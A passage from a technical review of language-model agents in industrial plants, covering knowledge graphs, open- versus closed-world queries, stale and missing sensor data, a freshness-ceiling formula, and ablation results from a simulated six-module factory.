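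The other way is to store only the address of the value. *Agentic AI-enabled Semantic Commissioning of a Cognitive Digital Twin for Reconfigurable Manufacturing* (Liu, Xu and Polzer, 2026) records the OPC UA address of each machine's live data in the graph, next to its technical specifications. Software can then find the relevant equipment in the graph and read current values and their quality codes from the machine. This is usually the better choice for control, because the graph never holds a reading that could go stale. However, it depends on correct addresses. If the node for the level in B203 has the address of the sensor on B202, the model receives a current reading from the wrong tank.

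In either case, the graph must show what kind of value a number is. Alimin and Schweidtmann illustrate RDF with the triple (Pump1, hasPressure, 50psi), in which the 50 psi could be the pump's rated pressure, its set point or a past measurement. CPSMod avoids this ambiguity by attaching a data element to each quantity, with one description for the type of quantity and another for the particular value.

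When technicians modify the plant, somebody has to update the graph too. The safest approach is to generate the graph from a source that engineers must change anyway. In the gas turbine system, a program builds the whole graph in one pass from a file exported by the controller's engineering tool, so it can rebuild the graph after every change to the control program. That file covers the control logic but not physical changes such as a rerouted pipe.

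Liu and colleagues use a camera above a robot cell to detect when equipment has moved or changed. An agent then retrieves the matching 3D models, extracts specifications from manuals and connects the live data. If the image is unclear, the agent asks a person. A camera can't detect a new pressure limit or a changed interlock, so it can supplement a plant's procedure for approving modifications but not replace it. Stored queries also need to be checked after changes. If an engineer renames a relation in the T-Box, every query that uses the old name returns no results.

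### What an empty result means

Ontologies follow the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement is unknown and not false. Ordinary databases usually follow the closed-world assumption, so a passenger who isn't on the list isn't on the flight. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, set out the difference as a procedure. Software first derives everything it can from the facts and rules. If the statement in question is among the results, it is true, and if the records explicitly deny it, it is false. In the remaining case, the answer depends on the assumption:

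- **Open world:** unknown.
- **Closed world:** false.
- **Local closed world:** false if somebody has declared the records for that relation complete, and otherwise unknown.

Suppose that the agent wants to switch to the bypass and first asks which interlocks apply to P102:

```
SELECT ?interlock WHERE { :P102 :hasInterlock ?interlock }
```

The result is empty, which could mean that P102 has no interlock, that nobody has entered the interlocks for this module yet, that an engineer attached the interlock to the module instead of the pump, or that the relation has a different name in this graph. A yes-or-no query makes the problem worse, because SPARQL's ASK form returns "false" whenever it finds no match. According to Abdallah, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM-GNN Integration for Open-World Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs*, software for answering questions from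 knowledge graphs also traditionally assumes a closed world, in which anything missing from the graph is false.

If the model concludes that there is no interlock, it will plan to start P102. If the interlock is programmed into the PLC, the PLC will block the command, and the recovery will fail because of an interlock that the prompt didn't mention. If the restriction exists only in a written procedure, nothing will prevent the pump from starting.

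Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models make this mistake in *When Absence Is Evidence*. Each test question asked about something that didn't appear in the evidence, and the researchers varied only whether the evidence covered the whole question. The right answer was "no" if the evidence was complete within its scope and that scope contained the question's. Otherwise it was "unknown". Without further instructions, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" in 37% of the cases that called for "unknown", Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. The tests used synthetic records from fields such as medicine and law, not plant data. All three are small models, which engineers tend to choose when an agent must answer quickly.

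Instructions helped, but often reduced one error while increasing another. Min and colleagues compared a prompt that only explained the rule with one that told Qwen to prefer "unknown" in doubtful cases. The second prompt cut false "no" answers from 27% to 13% but raised needless "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%. In a plant, a false "no" could start a pump that should stay off, and a needless "unknown" calls an operator who isn't needed. Neither error is acceptable if it happens often, partly because operators learn to ignore an agent that keeps asking.

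Belardinelli and colleagues found mostly the second kind of error. Their prompts stated which assumption applied and which relations were complete, so the models didn't have to judge coverage themselves. Under the local closed-world rule, Mistral Medium 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro always correctly answered "unknown" when the records were incomplete. When the records were complete and the correct answer was "no", they were right in only 57% and 62% of cases, respectively. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right, which shows that a language model can do the task. Together, the two studies suggest that stating completeness explicitly prevents many of the dangerous errors, though an agent may then be too hesitant.

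Engineers can do more in the graph and the surrounding code than in the prompt. They can record completeness for each relation and each part of the plant, for example "interlocks of the mixing module: complete, imported from the controller on 2 March". The scope matters because a complete list of the interlocks in the PLC doesn't cover those in the separate safety system. They can also record an explicit "none", but this takes deliberate effort. *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026), on a knowledge graph for biodiversity research, reports that when a form contained the answer "none", the conversion to a graph created no link, so a checked absence looked the same as missing data. A separate status property, with values such as "none, checked" and "not yet checked", preserves the distinction.

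With such a property in place, a completeness check can list every pump that still needs attention:

```
SELECT ?pump WHERE {
  ?pump a :Pump .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?pump :hasInterlock ?i }
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?pump :interlockStatus "none, checked" }
}
```

This wouldn't reveal a pump with one recorded interlock and one missing, so engineers should also compare the totals with the controller's own list. Finally, ordinary code can apply the local closed-world rule before the model receives anything. The prompt would then contain "No interlock recorded for P102; the list for this module may be incomplete" instead of an empty list. Abdallah and colleagues instead combine a language model with a neural network that predicts the missing facts. That may be useful for general questions, but a predicted interlock isn't enough to justify starting a pump.

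Statistics about a graph can hide the same gap. *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz, 2026) generates a cause-and-effect table from a CPSMod graph of a mixing and bottling plant. The table has 15 rows and covers all eight faults in the graph. The paper describes this as complete coverage, but it is complete only for the faults that somebody had entered. The query also starts from the safety actions and works back to the faults, so it would produce no row for a fault without a recorded action, which is the kind an engineer most needs to see.

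### The work of building the graph

Vyas and colleagues call the effort of building the graph a key limitation of their fault-recovery system. Their software needs structured input, but many plants have only drawings and documents. Gill and colleagues say that ontology experts are scarce and that other engineers find ontologies hard to work with. In their method, engineers still define the functions, assign them to equipment and write the equations by hand before scripts take over. *Integrating Ontology Design with the CRISP-DM in the context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) divides the work between software experts, who turn domain knowledge into a lightweight ontology, and ontology experts, who develop it into a full one. Templates reduce some of the repetition. For their cause-and-effect table, Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz described each typical fault once, such as a valve stuck closed, and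 then used a query to apply it to each valve.

How much of the graph can be built automatically depends on the source material. If a plant has "smart" P&IDs in the DEXPI data format, a program can convert them to a graph directly. Alimin and Schweidtmann did this and found that models answered questions about the diagrams 18% more accurately from the graph than from images. GPT-5-mini with one of the simpler retrieval tools gave their best combination of cost and accuracy. It was 91% accurate and cost $0.004 per task. But most industrial P&IDs still exist only as PDFs or on paper.

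*From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (Zhu, Duong and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that can read images, to convert two diagrams into graphs. One diagram had 38 items and 53 connections, and the other had 73 items and 101 connections. The graphs were more accurate when the work was split into two stages. The model first listed the equipment tags in the drawing. A separate instance, which couldn't see the drawing, then worked out the connections from the tags, a short description of the process and general rules of plant design. This works when a plant is conventional and its tags are consistent, as they were in both tests. However, it can easily miss an unusual bypass that doesn't follow from the tags, and a recovery agent can't guess unusual connections from its training. An engineer would need to check every connection against the drawing before an agent relied on it.

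Liu and colleagues report the largest time saving. Their system set up a digital twin of four pieces of equipment in about two hours, compared with several weeks for a skilled engineer. They measured the setup time and the accuracy of the image recognition (97.2%), but not how many of the extracted specifications and data addresses were correct. If people have to verify those, the saving will be smaller.

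### When a table or a long prompt is enough

A small plant may not need an ontology or knowledge graph. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, put a plain-text description of a similar mixing module directly into the prompt, with no retrieval. The fault was a clogged pipe, and the remedy was to increase the pump's power. GPT-4o got all 15 expected actions right and used about 16,000 tokens. When the researchers replaced the description with the module's simulation code, it got 12 right and used 81,000. They point out that a fixed description gives the model the same complete information every time and avoids the delays and inconsistencies of retrieval. It also removes the risk that a query returns nothing, but the description itself could still leave out an interlock.

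For a plant of this size, even the language model may be unnecessary. Five types of fault and eight normal states make 40 combinations, and an engineer could write the correct response to each in a table for ordinary software to look up. Vyas and colleagues see a use for the model where recovery means balancing several set points, fault descriptions are in ordinary language, or engineers keep adding equipment. They don't propose it as a replacement for searches like the table lookup.

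Both alternatives become impractical as a plant grows. Three coupled modules with eight states each have 512 joint states, not counting failures. Long prompts are similarly limited. In earlier work by Alimin and Schweidtmann's group, the raw data file for one simple P&ID page came to more than 150,000 tokens.

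## How missing and out-of-date data lead to wrong decisions

Plant data can be missing, out of date or wrong, whether they reach a language model through a snapshot, a tool call or a knowledge graph. A model that reasons correctly from such data can still choose the wrong action. These failures fall into seven kinds that need different remedies, and a timestamp exposes only some of them.

### Kinds of data failure

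| Failure | Factory example | Can a timestamp reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Absent value | The level sensor in a tank fails, and the server returns no number | Not needed: the empty field and status code show it |
| Stale value | The prompt gives a tank level of 42%, but an operator has filled the tank since that reading | Yes, if it shows when the value was last confirmed |
| Fresh but false value (silent fault) | An assembly module reports that it has placed a block, but the plate is empty | No |
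| Mixed snapshot | Software reads one tank before a transfer and the other after it, so the same liquid appears in both | Yes, if every value has its own timestamp |
| Wrong tag or unit | The model takes a flow of 10 gallons per minute for 10 litres per minute | No |
| Outdated plant knowledge | Technicians rerouted a pipe in May, but the knowledge graph dates from March | Only by comparison with a dated record of modifications |
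| Incomplete retrieval | A search returns five of the six interlocks on a pump | No |

An attacker who alters plant data can produce any of these failures and can falsify the timestamps and status codes as well.

A missing value is the easiest failure to notice, if the software passes the error on to the model. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) had six models work through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or operating a simulated vehicle, while a test program tampered with single tool calls. When a tool returned an explicit error, the models treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20–60%, they did so in only 58.8%. Some of those detections were probably luck, because the models also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked.

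When Kraishan told two of the models to check every result, they still detected about 60% of wrong values. Models that reason at length before answering had a fault detection rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their ordinary counterparts. All six models were small or at least a year old, so newer ones may do better. Still, it is safer to check plausibility in the code that puts the value into the prompt. That code can reject a tank level above 100%, or one that rises faster than the pump could fill the tank.

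Such a check can't catch a false value that is physically possible. The assembly module in the table has one of the silent faults that Køhle and colleagues simulated, and only evidence from the separate inspection module could show that its report was false.

Stale values are harder to detect than the table suggests, because the "last confirmed" time can be an inference. An OPC UA server renews a value's server timestamp even when no new value arrives, as long as the connection to the source is good. The source may be another server, as in an example from the OPC Foundation's *7.11.4 ServerTimestamp*. In that case, the renewed timestamp is right only if the other server is still checking the sensor. After a connection is lost, according to the OPC Foundation, the time when the last good value was verified is no longer available, so nobody can calculate the value's age.

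An accurate timestamp also helps only if something acts on it. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether an assistant should answer from data it already had or call the tool again, given the time that had passed. They then gave models the same choice, with timestamps on every message. Guessing would have scored 50%, and no model scored above 65%. The conversations were about things like reservations and share prices, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But checking whether data is older than a set limit takes only a simple subtraction, so there is little reason to leave it to even a newer model.

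In a mixed snapshot, every value is correct for its own moment, but the combination never existed. If the software accepts stored readings up to five seconds old, two values in the same snapshot can be almost five seconds apart. If a pump is moving 10 litres a second from one tank to another, the snapshot can count nearly 50 litres twice or miss them, and a model might diagnose a leak. Software can detect this by comparing the server timestamps, and can read everything again if they are too far apart. Source timestamps are less suitable, partly because each comes from its data source's own clock, as the OPC Foundation's *7.11.3 SourceTimestamp* explains.

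A wrong unit can stay hidden for a long time. *MarkovSim* (2026), a study of agents that build computer simulations in many steps, reports a case in which two steps used different units. The error passed the check on its own step and was discovered only when the agent extracted the results. By then nearly the whole model depended on it, and the attempted repair ended the run without a result. Before an agent goes live in a plant, engineers can test tags and units by changing one thing at a time, such as opening one valve, and watching which reading responds and by how much.

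*OntoAct* (2026) studies outdated plant knowledge in a simulated plant based on the video game *Factorio*. The agent inherits records of the plant, but in some scenarios a machine's configuration no longer matches the plan. Checking a machine takes five or ten seconds of simulated time, so the agent has to decide when to doubt the records. A model may use an outdated value even when the prompt contains the correction. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues describe an office assistant that used the ZIP code from a stored postal address, although the current email thread had corrected it. A model controlling a plant could likewise apply a tank's old maximum level despite a shift note that lowers it. It is safer for the software to remove the superseded entry than to supply both and let the model choose.

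If retrieval returns only five of the relevant interlocks, nothing in the list shows that others are missing. The effect on the model is the same as if the missing interlocks were absent from the knowledge graph. Entries can also be lost when software cuts a long result to fit the model's input limit. In that case, the software can count the dropped entries and include the number in the prompt.

### Data age at the moment of action

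A reading can be current when the model decides but out of date by the time the machine moves. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) presents a theory built around this difference, which describes a decision with a set of six times. The table applies them to an invented example in which liquid is transferred into a tank that must have room for it.

| Time | Meaning | Example |
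|---|---|---|
| t_w | Somebody or something records the evidence | 12:00:00, the level reading last changes |
| t_v | Last verification of the evidence | 12:04:00, the server confirms the level |
| t_d | Decision | 12:04:05, the model chooses the transfer |
| t_r | Last chance to revise the decision | 12:04:33, the software can still withdraw the command |
| t_a | Action | 12:04:35, liquid starts to flow |
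| t_e | Observation of the outcome | 12:06:00, the level shows whether the transfer worked |

The age of the evidence when the action occurs has two parts:

t_a − t_v = (t_d − t_v) + (t_a − t_d)

The difference (t_d − t_v) is the freshness gap, here 5 seconds, and (t_a − t_d) is the execution gap, here 30 seconds. The model's response time is part of the freshness gap because the model reasons from data that the software read beforehand. It accounts for most of the 5 seconds if the agent is as fast as the one Vyas and colleagues tested. Faster data connections don't shorten the execution gap, which covers everything that happens after the decision, such as waiting for the machine to finish its current job, an operator's approval or the slow opening of a valve.

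Merimi and colleagues assume that a fact changes at a constant average rate λ. The time until the next change then follows an exponential distribution, and the probability that the fact still holds when the action occurs is

P = exp(−λ × freshness gap) × exp(−λ × execution gap)

The freshness gap can't be negative, so its factor is at most 1. This gives the result they call the freshness ceiling:

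P ≤ exp(−λ × execution gap)

The probability can't exceed this value, however fresh the data were at the time of the decision. Only information that arrives later can raise it.

Suppose the tank switches between "has room" and "full" once a minute on average, because other machines also fill and empty it. With an execution gap of 30 seconds, the chance that the tank still has room when the liquid starts to flow is at most exp(−30/60), or 61%. If the reading was already 5 seconds old at the decision, the chance falls to exp(−35/60), or 56%. If the tank's state changes only once an hour on average, the chance after the same 35 seconds is exp(−35/3600), or 99%.

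To keep a 99% chance that a fact is still true when the agent acts on it, the fact's total age must stay below about 1% of the average time between changes. That is 0.6 seconds for a fact that changes every minute, 36 seconds for one that changes every hour, and nearly five minutes for one that changes once in an eight-hour shift. An agent that makes 100 such decisions a day would still act on an outdated fact about once a day, and whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences.

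Most decisions depend on more than one fact. If all n facts must hold and they change independently, the rates add up:

P ≤ exp(−execution gap × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ))

With ten facts that each change hourly, a 30-second gap leaves at most a 92% chance that all of them are still current. Adding a single fact that changes every minute reduces this to 56%, so the fastest-changing fact usually has the largest effect. These figures assume that the facts change independently, which is often unrealistic in a plant, where one power failure can stop ten machines. If all ten hourly facts always changed together, the limit would be 99% instead of 92%.

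On these figures, a language-model agent can reasonably choose another machine after a breakdown, send an order to a different line or adjust the heating of a building, because the facts behind those decisions usually hold for minutes or hours. A PLC, not the agent, should push a passing workpiece off a belt or close the inlet of a tank that is seconds from overflowing. Tasks such as starting a transfer fall in between, because the facts can change within a minute, and the agent needs a further check before it acts.

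Engineers can estimate λ from the plant's data archive by counting how often a fact changed and dividing by the time covered. They first have to define the fact in terms of the decision. A tank level is never exactly constant, but "there is room for another 200 litres" may stay true for an hour.

Many factory facts don't follow the constant-rate assumption. Suppose a machine changes state exactly once every minute. If the software has just recorded a change, the state will certainly still hold 30 seconds later. If it reads the state at a random point in the cycle, the chance that the state will still hold 30 seconds later is 50%. For the same average rate, the formula gives 61% in both cases. Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that real facts change in bursts. This matters most for fault recovery, because the agent starts work when pressures, positions and alarms are changing much faster than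 in the quiet weeks that make up most of the archive.

The formula also treats the first change as final, but a valve that closes may open again. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of agents' stored knowledge, models this by letting a fact change from its recorded value and back at separate rates. If both rates are once a minute, the chance that the record is right after 30 seconds is 68%, and it falls towards 50% instead of zero. This is of little help for control, since a transfer may depend on the valve having stayed open throughout.

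### How the theory was tested

Merimi and colleagues tested their predictions on invented everyday decisions, such as choosing a restaurant, a train or a hike. In one, an assistant picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces emergency works at the substation that supplies the restaurant's district. This notice is decisive for the choice, though it doesn't mention the restaurant. The researchers generated hundreds of notices, most of them irrelevant, and compared ways of choosing which to show the model before its last chance to revise its decision.

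They tested three sets of decisions. In a set of 110, the decisive notice named either the chosen option or something that option depended on, according to the original evidence. A set of 75 added many misleading notices about the option itself. In the hardest set, of 128, half the decisive notices used another name for a dependency or referred to something further upstream, like the substation.

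With no later news, accuracy was 45.5%, 36.0% and 50.0% in the three sets, exactly the share of decisions that were still right at the time of action. This match follows from the design, because decisions that received no news kept their original choice without another call to the model. Merimi and colleagues nevertheless present it as confirmation of the freshness ceiling. The changes in the scenarios also didn't occur at a constant rate, so the result doesn't test the exponential formula.

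The tests are more informative about what happens once news arrives. The table shows results for the hardest set. "Watch conditions" are three to eight events that should make the agent reconsider a decision. Claude wrote them for all three models at the time of the decision. The misleading notices counted here were about things that the stored background facts mention but the decision doesn't depend on.

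| Notices delivered | Share of decisive notices delivered | Misleading notices delivered, of 96 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 accuracy | Qwen3-235B accuracy | Ministral 8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those matching the decision's own text | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Those matching the text or any background fact | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Those matching the text or watch conditions | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
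| All | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Only the decisive ones | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When models received a decisive notice, they switched to the better option in at least 90.6% of cases. It was harder to deliver that notice without many others. Matching notices against the decision's own text found only 12.5% of those that named something upstream. Broader matching found all of them but also brought in misleading notices, which led the weaker models to abandon decisions that were still right. Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol handled the extra notices well, and GPT-6.1 Sol was 100% accurate on the set of 75 even when it received every notice.

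Most of the remaining errors concerned when a change takes effect. When a disruption had ended before the planned activity began, Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B still abandoned the decision in all 16 cases. When the disruption would begin only after the activity, Ministral again abandoned every decision and Qwen kept 31%. Claude made neither mistake. Ordinary code can help the weaker models. On the set of 75, a rule that removed notices whose start time was too late raised Qwen's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%, although a gain of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

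The scenarios are synthetic and not industrial. The time between decision and action ranged from three hours to three days, and the news arrived in tidy sentences with stated times. The closest factory equivalent is a maintenance notice. If the compressed air will be off from 14:00 to 14:30, an agent shouldn't cancel a job planned for 15:00, but it should cancel one planned for 14:15, even if the notice mentions only the compressor and not the gripper that needs its air. A knowledge graph could supply the link between the two. The tests don't show how models handle sensor values that change within seconds. Simulated plants can also fail to test this. In *OntoAct*, for example, the plant's clock advances when the agent acts but not while the model is reasoning.

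### Remedies for stale and missing data

An expiry limit makes software discard or re-read any value older than a set age. The limit should differ from signal to signal. In *ChurnBench*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) tested scheduled refreshing on synthetic company records, refreshing user accounts daily, prices weekly and contract terms monthly. After 28 days, 4 of 180 answers were wrong because of out-of-date data, compared with 45 without refreshing. All four errors came from prices. The contract terms were the oldest data but caused no errors, because contracts rarely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change, which is also the quantity in the exponent of the freshness ceiling.

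An expiry limit has to allow for the execution gap, the time between a decision and its effect. For a fact that changes hourly, a 99% target allows a total age of 36 seconds. If the action takes effect 30 seconds after the decision, the reading can be at most 6 seconds old when the model decides. For a fact that changes every minute, the total allowance is 0.6 seconds, so with the same 30-second gap no expiry limit is short enough. The system also has to check the age of each reading when it arrives. The OPC Foundation's *5.11.2.2 Parameters* describes a client that accepts an age of 500 milliseconds but receives a value 600 milliseconds old, because the server took 100 milliseconds to start on the request.

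Re-reading before actuation deals with the execution gap. Just before the software sends the command, it reads the relevant values again and cancels if one has changed. If half a second passes between this reading and the start of the flow, the chance that the tank still has room rises from 56% to 99%, even though the fact changes every minute. However, about 44% of decisions fail the check, and the model has to start again. With a fact that changes every ten seconds, about 97% would fail, so the agent would hardly ever act.

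The check must cover every fact the decision relied on, so the software has to store those facts with the decision. The check must also ignore changes that don't matter. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, tested several checking methods on agents that operate web pages, where the screen may change before the agent clicks. One method compared the pixels around the target just before each click. The agent's success rate was 33.3% with this check and 39.5% with no check, partly because the check couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that made the click wrong. Plant software would make the equivalent mistake if it cancelled a transfer because the level had moved from 42.0% to 42.1%.

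Software can also monitor the plant continuously and cancel a pending action as soon as a stated condition becomes true. This is faster than a check at the end, because the model doesn't spend time finishing a plan that is already useless. Su and colleagues built a version of this in which a small model monitors the screen. It can interrupt the main model's reasoning when something important changes and discard an action whose target has moved. The agent succeeded in 44.2% of runs on 49 web tasks. Without the ability to discard actions, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. This difference is better evidence than the success rates, because there were so few tasks.

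*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) avoids some of the restarts by adding new observations to the prompt while the model is still reasoning. In the video game *Frogger*, this lets an agent revise its plan in time to avoid a collision. Neither method helps if the situation changes faster than the model can reason, as Su and colleagues note of their own system. Cancelling also works only until the revision deadline. For example, once a robot has applied glue to a part, the software can't undo that step, though it can still stop the next one.

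An interlock is better than any of these checks for a condition that must always hold, because the PLC tests the condition in the same cycle in which it would start the pump. The other remedies mainly prevent wasted work and cover conditions that have no interlock.

When data are absent, the software has nothing to re-read and needs a fallback. The status code often indicates why the data are missing, which can determine the response. If the server is still waiting for its first value, the agent can wait too. A failed sensor or a configuration error requires a technician.

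The plant keeps running when a signal is lost, so engineers have to decide for each signal whether the software should hold the last command or stop the equipment. Holding is usually fine for a conveyor with no load. If a tank's level sensor fails, holding the inlet valve open leads to an overflow, so the software should close it. Stopping a cooling pump, however, may be the most dangerous option. A time limit makes holding safer. If the tank had 200 litres of free space at the last good reading and fills at 2 litres a second, the software can hold for at most 100 seconds from that reading, minus the time the valve needs to close. Engineers should program this fallback in ordinary code so it doesn't depend on the model's answer.

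## Experiments that supply or withhold plant state and plant knowledge

If missing data cause wrong decisions, an agent should do better with the data than without them. Researchers test this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to measure what it contributed. If S is the share of tasks that the agent completes, the measured effect of the component is

Δ = S(full system) − S(system without the component)

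The measured effect of removing a component depends on what else the system contains. If a tank's level appears both in the prompt and in the result of a tool call, removing either one may change nothing, although the agent would fail if both were gone. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a study of robots that move around and handle objects, therefore measured its components in two ways, first adding them in sequence and then removing them one at a time from the finished system. On the same 100 episodes, removing a component lowered the success rate from 47% to between 35% and 41%, depending on the component.

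The mix of tasks also matters, because a small average effect can hide a component that some tasks need. In *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), removing a robot's record of its route lowered success by 90 and 46 percentage points on the two tasks that needed the record. Averaged over all 16 tasks in the study, those two losses come to 8.5 points. The experiment also gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. On one task the robot never formed a route record, yet its success rate still fell by 16 points when the researchers removed that feature, with 50 episodes per version.

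Few industrial studies separately test the kinds of information that an agent receives. *Narrow and Deep* (2026), a study of an agent for one equipment system, reports that earlier work usually supplied the meaning of the tags, the links between machines, the procedures and past incidents together, and compared this with supplying none of them. This comparison can show whether the information helps as a whole, but not which parts of it help.

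### The Siemens factory experiment

Köhle and colleagues withheld only the plant state. They ran nine tasks, ten times each, in a simulated six-module factory. They used Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, on a single workstation graphics card. Tasks 1 to 6 cover ordinary orders, including one task with an empty magazine, one with a defective block and one with two simultaneous orders. Tasks 7 to 9 each contain a hidden fault.

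The researchers compared three arrangements of agents, each of which had the state snapshot in every prompt. In the orchestrator arrangement, one agent runs the conveyor and instructs a separate agent for each of the six modules around it. In the peer-to-peer arrangement, the six module agents message each other without a coordinator. In the monolithic arrangement, a single agent has the tools for the whole factory. The last column of the table shows the ablation, which used only the single agent.

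| Task | Orchestrator | Peer-to-peer | Single agent | Single agent without injected state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6: no hidden fault | 59 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 59 or 60 of 60 |
| 7: every block in the first assembly module is defective | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 8: the first assembly module reports success but places no blocks | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
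| 9: one conveyor segment reports success but doesn't move the plate | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All tasks | 78 of 90 (87%) | 84 of 90 (93%) | 84 of 90 (93%) | 79 or 80 of 90 (88%) |

The systems did well on different tasks, which the overall rates don't show. In the failed runs of task 7, the orchestrator kept sending the plate between assembly and inspection until time ran out, without trying the second assembly module, possibly because its prompt specified which module handles which type of block. On task 9, where a conveyor segment was blocked, the orchestrator sent the plate the other way round in all ten runs. Köhle and colleagues attribute this to its narrower job, which was only routing and coordination. The single agent often got stuck in long series of retries, and the peer-to-peer agents had to pass word of the blockage from one to another.

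All three arrangements had the same kind of state information, but their success rates on task 9 ranged from 40% to 100%. Even with only ten runs each, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01 by Fisher's exact test). The way work is divided among agents can therefore greatly affect results even when the plant state is available to all of them.

Even when the single agent and the orchestrator solved Task 9, they used more tool calls than the minimum of 21. The single agent used between 59 and 88 in its successful runs, and the orchestrator between 26 and 71. In a simulation the extra calls take only time and computing, but in a factory each could move a belt or use up a block. The experiment also has no conventional program for comparison, such as one that reverses the conveyor after two failed attempts.

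### How strong the evidence for state injection is

In the ablation, Köhle and colleagues removed the state snapshot from the single agent's prompt, and the overall solve rate fell from 93% to 88%. They name four lost runs, two on task 9 and one each on tasks 7 and 8, which would leave 80 successes out of 90, or about 89%. The reported 88% fits 79 successes better, so there may have been one more failure elsewhere.

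If the snapshot had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.3 for 84 successes against 79 and about 0.4 for 84 against 80, using Fisher's exact test. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between 84 and 79 runs from roughly 3 points in favour of leaving the snapshot out to 14 points in favour of including it.

The hard tasks alone lead to the same conclusion. On the three hidden-fault tasks, the agent solved 24 of 30 runs with the snapshot and 20 of 30 without it (p ≈ 0.4). On the conveyor fault, the drop from 40% to 20% is a difference of two runs (p ≈ 0.6). If those were the true rates, a good chance of detecting the difference would require about 80 runs of each version, or roughly a day of computing on one machine at about seven minutes per solved run. Detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points near the overall success rates would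 take about 500 runs of each version.

Köhle and colleagues nevertheless conclude that state injection is "critical" for reliable fault diagnosis. That is too strong for these numbers, but they may still be right about the effect. The losses they name all occurred on the hidden-fault tasks, where one would expect them, and their explanation is plausible. An agent that must work out the plate's position from its own past calls can't easily tell a hardware fault from an error in its own reasoning.

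The experiment may also understate the effect. The researchers tested only the single agent, because it issues every command itself and can reconstruct the factory's state from its own history. They consider injection necessary for the other two arrangements, where each agent has only part of that history, but they didn't test this. The single agent had a perfect score on tasks 1 to 6, so the snapshot couldn't improve it there. The ablation changed only the text in the prompt, so if the filter that hides impossible tools was still running, the agent still got some information about the state.

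Besides adding tokens, the snapshot increased the average time for a solved run from 128 seconds to 163 seconds.

### Which data could expose the silent conveyor fault

Even a clear result would depend on where the state tracker gets its information, and Köhle and colleagues describe two sources. In their general design, the tracker collects reports of completed operations. In their description of the simulation, the tracker receives an event each time the simulated factory's own state changes. The two sources agree as long as everything works. When the conveyor fails to move a plate from position 0 to position 1 but reports success, they don't:

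| Source of the tracker's data | Plate's recorded position | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The conveyor's completion report | 1 | The snapshot repeats the false report |
| The simulation's own state changes | 0 | The model can compare the position with its last command and notice the failure |

Only the second source can reveal the fault. The orchestrator's perfect score on task 9 suggests that the agents had access to the true position, although they could also have noticed that the next module's tools stayed unavailable.

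A real conveyor would need a sensor at the destination to supply the true position. With that sensor, the PLC can check it before reporting success, and the fault is no longer silent. Silent faults are therefore most likely where the sensor is missing or the completion report doesn't use it. If the sensor is missing, the tracker has no better source than the false report either.

Task 8 is more realistic in this respect because the evidence that the blocks are missing comes from a separate inspection module, which many factories have. The agent can get this evidence by calling a tool, which may be why the single agent solved the task nine times out of ten even without injected state.

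### Knowledge that the model may already have

Other experiments have varied plant knowledge or general engineering knowledge, mostly in tasks that don't directly involve running a machine. An early example is *Generation of Asset Administration Shell with Large Language Model Agents* (2024), which Xia includes in his thesis. An asset administration shell is a standardised digital description of a piece of equipment. The system took the bare names and values from data sheets and wrote definitions, units and intended uses for them. In one version, it first retrieved similar entries from ECLASS, a dictionary of technical properties.

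One study tested four models on 20 components, such as sensors and controllers, and seven graduate students rated 2,259 results. Retrieval significantly improved every quality rating for Llama 2, the weakest model, but made no significant difference for GPT-3.5, Mixtral or WizardLM. Processing took about 4.2 times as long with retrieval. The paper's hypothesis, which it calls the "cheat sheet effect", is that retrieval helps only if it adds something the model doesn't already have. All four models are now about three years old or older, so their ranking is out of date, but the hypothesis can still be tested.

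*Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (2026) compared agents without supplied knowledge, with retrieval and with an ontology, in 600 runs on business tasks from five industries. For established terminology, the ontology made no significant difference with any of three models. Its other effects were larger when the study included Vietnamese-language industries, which the models' training covers less well. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), industrial agents hallucinated at a rate of 43% without an ontology to constrain them. One example is a query about a machine called BOND-1 in a plant whose equipment list contains only S4. A model's training can teach it what a bonding machine is, but not what a particular plant calls it.

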